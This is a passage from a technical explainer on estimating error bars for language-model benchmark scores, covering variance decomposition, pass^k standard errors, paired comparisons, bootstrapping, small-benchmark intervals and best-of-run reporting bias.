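The between-input variance measures how much the true mean reward varies across inputs. The within-input variance measures how much single rewards vary on the same input. When rewards are 0 or 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a reward of 1 on that input. Using more inputs reduces what both variances contribute to the error in the estimated mean reward, while taking more samples per input reduces only the within-input contribution.

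Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats benchmark questions as draws from a larger unseen population. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-input variance is 1/12 and the average within-input variance is 1/6. Taking two samples per input instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, taking four reduces it by half, and no number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

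If the claim concerns only the inputs in this benchmark, the first term disappears, and enough samples can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. A company that tests an agent on the exact 50 tasks it will perform can reasonably leave out the first term. A claim that one model is better at programming, based on 500 programming tasks, needs both terms because it generalises to other tasks.

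The formula doesn't cover every way a benchmark can differ from the population. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Related inputs also carry less information than independent ones. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has the same questions in many languages, and a model that fails a question in one language will often fail it in another. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic models, allowing for such groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text.

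### Twenty tasks with twenty runs each

Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and 20 runs per task. The agent succeeded in 48.25% of the 400 runs. Its standard error depends on the calculation:

| Calculation | Standard error | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Run noise only | 0.020 | success rate on these 20 tasks |
| All 400 runs treated as independent | 0.025 | neither |
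| Both sources of variation | 0.073 | success rate on tasks of this kind |

The middle figure would be right for 400 different tasks with one run each. With only 20 tasks, it gives a 95% margin of about 5 points for the wider population of tasks, when the correct margin is about 14. It is also slightly too large for a claim about these 20 tasks alone, because it counts some of the differences between tasks as run noise. When Milletarì and Kundu extended the simulation to 100 runs per task, the middle figure kept shrinking, while the correct one was still limited by having only 20 tasks.

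To calculate the correct standard error, the evaluator averages the runs on each task, takes the standard deviation of the 20 averages, and divides it by √20. This already includes the run noise, which makes the averages vary more. For a claim about these tasks alone, the evaluator instead computes p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) for each task, where p̂ is the observed success rate. The evaluator then averages these values, divides by the number of tasks, and takes the square root.

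### More inputs or more samples

With the same spread of success rates, an evaluator who can afford 400 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Inputs | Samples per input | Standard error for these inputs | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |

If new inputs took no effort to write, the best way to estimate the population mean would be to use each run on a new input. But one sample per input gives no information about the maximum or minimum over several samples. Good inputs also take a lot of work to write, so repeating runs on existing inputs is often an easier way to reduce the error.

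*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the between-input variance as a share of the total variance of single rewards. In this example, it is one-third. When it is close to 1, most of the variation comes from the inputs, so repeated runs add little to a claim about the population.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller considers true-or-false questions with a one-token answer, where the chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong. This removes the run noise but triples the between-input variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is therefore the same as with one sample at temperature 1, and the evaluator has tested a different generation method. If the answer is a single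 token, reading the model's probability for the correct token removes the run noise without either problem.

### Averages of maxima and minima

The same split applies to maxima and minima. The evaluator estimates max@k or min@k on each input with the formulas from the previous section, then takes the standard deviation of these estimates across inputs and divides by √M. For 100 inputs with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard errors are as follows:

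| Statistic | Samples per input | For these inputs | For the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Mean | 16 | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |
| pass@4 or pass^4 | 4 | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| pass@4 or pass^4 | 16 | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |

Extra samples improve estimates of the minimum and maximum more than estimates of the mean, because a pass^4 estimate from four samples can only be 0 or 1 on each input.

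*Are agent reliability rankings real?*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript, also analyses the sampling error of pass^k but, according to Milletarì and Kundu, does not carry that error from single tasks up to benchmark averages. That step matters for rankings such as Thinkingbox's, where the pass^20 figures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only 0.6 points. Each figure has a standard error of roughly two points, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

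In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) use the same approach for the similarity between an agent's outputs, computing one figure per input and a standard error across inputs. They assume every input has the same expected consistency, but the standard error doesn't need this assumption because the standard deviation across inputs includes any real differences between them.

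Averaging over many inputs gives a precise estimate of the four-sample minimum, but it doesn't show how the minimum would change with more samples. Suppose one method succeeds 99% of the time on every input, while another always succeeds on 96.1% of inputs and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass^4 of 96.1%, and testing a million inputs would only confirm that figure. But pass^100 is 37% for the first method and 96.1% for the second. In this case, the number of successes on each input would distinguish the methods, because the second always fails on either all four samples or none. Singh and Singh proved that in other cases even these counts cannot distinguish two methods.

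### Comparing methods input by input

Some inputs are hard for almost every method, so if two methods are run on different inputs, one may score higher because its inputs were easier. Running both on the same inputs lets the evaluator subtract one method's result from the other's on each input, which removes the effect of difficulty common to both methods.

Here are invented mean rewards for two methods on six inputs:

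| Input | Method V | Method W | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.075 |

The standard error of the average difference is

√( sum of (dᵢ − d̄)² / (M(M − 1)) ),

where dᵢ is the difference on input i and d̄ is the average difference. The squared deviations add up to 0.01375, so the standard error is √(0.01375/30), or 0.021. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would combine the two methods' own standard errors, 0.123 and 0.109, and get 0.165. W's lead is 3.5 standard errors with pairing and less than half a standard error without it. The same formula works for differences in max@k or min@k.

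With only six inputs, a 95% interval should extend 2.57 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard error is a rough estimate. This gives an interval of 0.020 to 0.130.

Pairing helps to the extent that the methods do well on the same inputs and badly on the same inputs. It does not help if their results are unrelated, and it increases the standard error if each method does well where the other does badly. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models.

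The comparison of the base and trained Qwen models on Thinkingbox shows how much the standard error of a gain depends on the way it is calculated. On the 98 retail tasks, training raised the mean by 3.9 points. The two means have standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points, so an unpaired comparison would give the gain a standard error of 5.9, too large to distinguish it from noise. Milletarì and Kundu report a standard error of 0.8 for the gain. Judging from their other figures, this seems to include only run noise, in which case it supports a claim about these 98 tasks but not about retail tasks in general. The success rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16, which is better evidence for the general claim. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 evaluations.

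Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of inputs must be about

M = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_V²/n + σ_W²/n) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across inputs of the true difference between the methods, and σ_V² and σ_W² are their average within-input variances. If both methods' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 727 inputs even with unlimited samples on each. Miller's figure is 969 because the paper uses 1/9 for ω², apparently due to an arithmetic error. With 198 inputs, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect is 12.9 points with one sample per input and 6.8 points with ten.

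### Resampling whole inputs

Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new benchmark by resampling the inputs of the existing one:

1. Draw M inputs at random from the benchmark's M inputs, allowing repeats.
2. For each input drawn, keep all the samples from both methods.
3. Calculate the average difference between the methods.
4. Repeat these steps about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

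Keeping each input's samples together when resampling preserves the difference between 20 runs on one task and one run on each of 20 tasks. Resampling all the runs as a single pool would repeat the mistake that gave 0.025 in the simulation. Resampling runs within an input would bias the maxima and minima in the same way as the plug-in estimate. If the inputs come in related groups, such as questions about the same passage, the evaluator should resample whole groups.

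Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many inputs, since the standard error formula gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the median difference or the chance that a method keeps its place in a ranking.

For the six inputs above, the bootstrap interval is 0.033 to 0.117, which is narrower than the formula's interval of 0.020 to 0.130. Six inputs are too few to show how much a new set of six might differ.

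### Intervals on small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many newer benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks gave worse results. Normal-theory intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow, as were bootstrap intervals.

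They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the usual standard error is zero, but both of these intervals run from about 84% to 100%.

Miller specifies a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree mainly about how many are enough. At 100 questions the shortfall is modest, and an interval about 10% wider would correct it on average. The shortfall matters more with 20 or 30 questions, or when a method gets nearly everything right.

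Bowyer and colleagues simulated one right-or-wrong answer per question, so their percentages don't apply directly to repeated samples. Entering 400 runs on 20 tasks into the Wilson formula would also be wrong, because the formula would again treat the runs as independent. Their simulation of grouped questions is more relevant, because repeated runs on one task resemble related questions about one passage. In that simulation, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every benchmark size.

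### Gaps that vanish on repetition

Small benchmarks can make random variation between runs look like progress. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested published mathematics models under common conditions. Two of the benchmarks it used, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer in a single run raises pass@1 by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

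The developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times and found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, did keep its gain. The table gives mean scores, with the standard deviation of a single run after the ± sign:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
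|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The mean of ten runs has a standard error about a third of the standard deviation of one run. DeepScaleR's lead over the starting model on AIME 2024 is therefore about three standard errors, while Open-RS2's is less than one.

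The paper's text gives a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. For 30 independent problems, the standard deviation can be at most 9.1 points, so 15 probably refers to the difference between high and low runs. The conclusions do not depend on the 15-point figure.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small, but more seeds reduce only the noise between runs. The choice of 30 problems alone contributes a standard error of nearly 7 points, estimated from the starting model's figures, to any claim about competition problems in general. A gain can also be specific to one set of problems. LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 but about a point lower on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as overfitting to the older competition, which more runs on the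 2024 problems would not have revealed.

The computing setup can also change the score. The same Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Methods being compared should therefore run on the same hardware and software if possible.

Some gains in the study were small or fragile, but reinforcement learning from Qwen's base models usually produced clear improvements. Oat-Zero-1.5B, trained this way, scored 73.5% on the 500 problems of MATH500, compared with 51.7% for its base model.

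Larger benchmarks reduce the noise between runs but do not remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and agent program, running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A 2-point improvement is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another if each was run only once.

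They calculate how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level:

| True difference | Runs of each agent at the median noise level |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

These numbers apply to differences on the same 500 tasks. If the methods' success rates varied as in the planning example above, then even with unlimited runs per task, we could reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more in the wider population of tasks. The success rates of two versions of one model are usually more closely correlated across tasks, so the detectable difference would be smaller.

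### Reporting the best of several runs

A developer who reports the best of several benchmark runs will usually report too high a score. In one setting that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%. Someone who ran the evaluation once more should expect about 23.9%, because the extra 2.5 points in the best run were luck.

If run scores are normally distributed, the earlier formula for the expected maximum also gives the expected score of the best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the best of three runs adds 1.3 points on average, the best of five adds 1.7, and the best of ten adds 2.3. The effect is much larger on a small benchmark such as AIME 2024, where the best of ten runs of the starting model would average about 36%, nearly as high as DeepScaleR's mean of 37%.

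A user with an exact check could obtain max@k but not the best run's score, because that run's luck does not carry over to new requests.

Trying several settings creates the same bias. If a developer tests ten equally good prompts with one run each and reports the highest score, that score is again about 2.3 points too high on average when the standard deviation is 1.5. If the prompts differ in quality, part of the top prompt's lead is real, but its score is still too high on average. A comparison is particularly unfair if the developer tries ten settings for a new method and one for the old.

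Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature separately for each model, then comparing the models at their best settings. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable temperature, but the developer should tune on separate inputs and give each method the same number of trials. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck of the original runs, but the setting may still happen to suit the benchmark's particular inputs, so the final test needs inputs that were not used to choose it.

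In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score as a function of the number of hyperparameter settings tried. The calculation is the same as for max@k, except that each trial is a whole training run instead of a sample. The resulting curve can show that one method is better after five trials and another after 50, which a single best score would not reveal.

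Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) replied in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the proposed estimator tended to give values that were too low because it drew from the observed scores with replacement, like the plug-in estimate of max@k in the previous section. They derived an unbiased alternative, which improves the estimate of the best score for a given number of trials, but readers can use it only if the developer reports how many trials there were.
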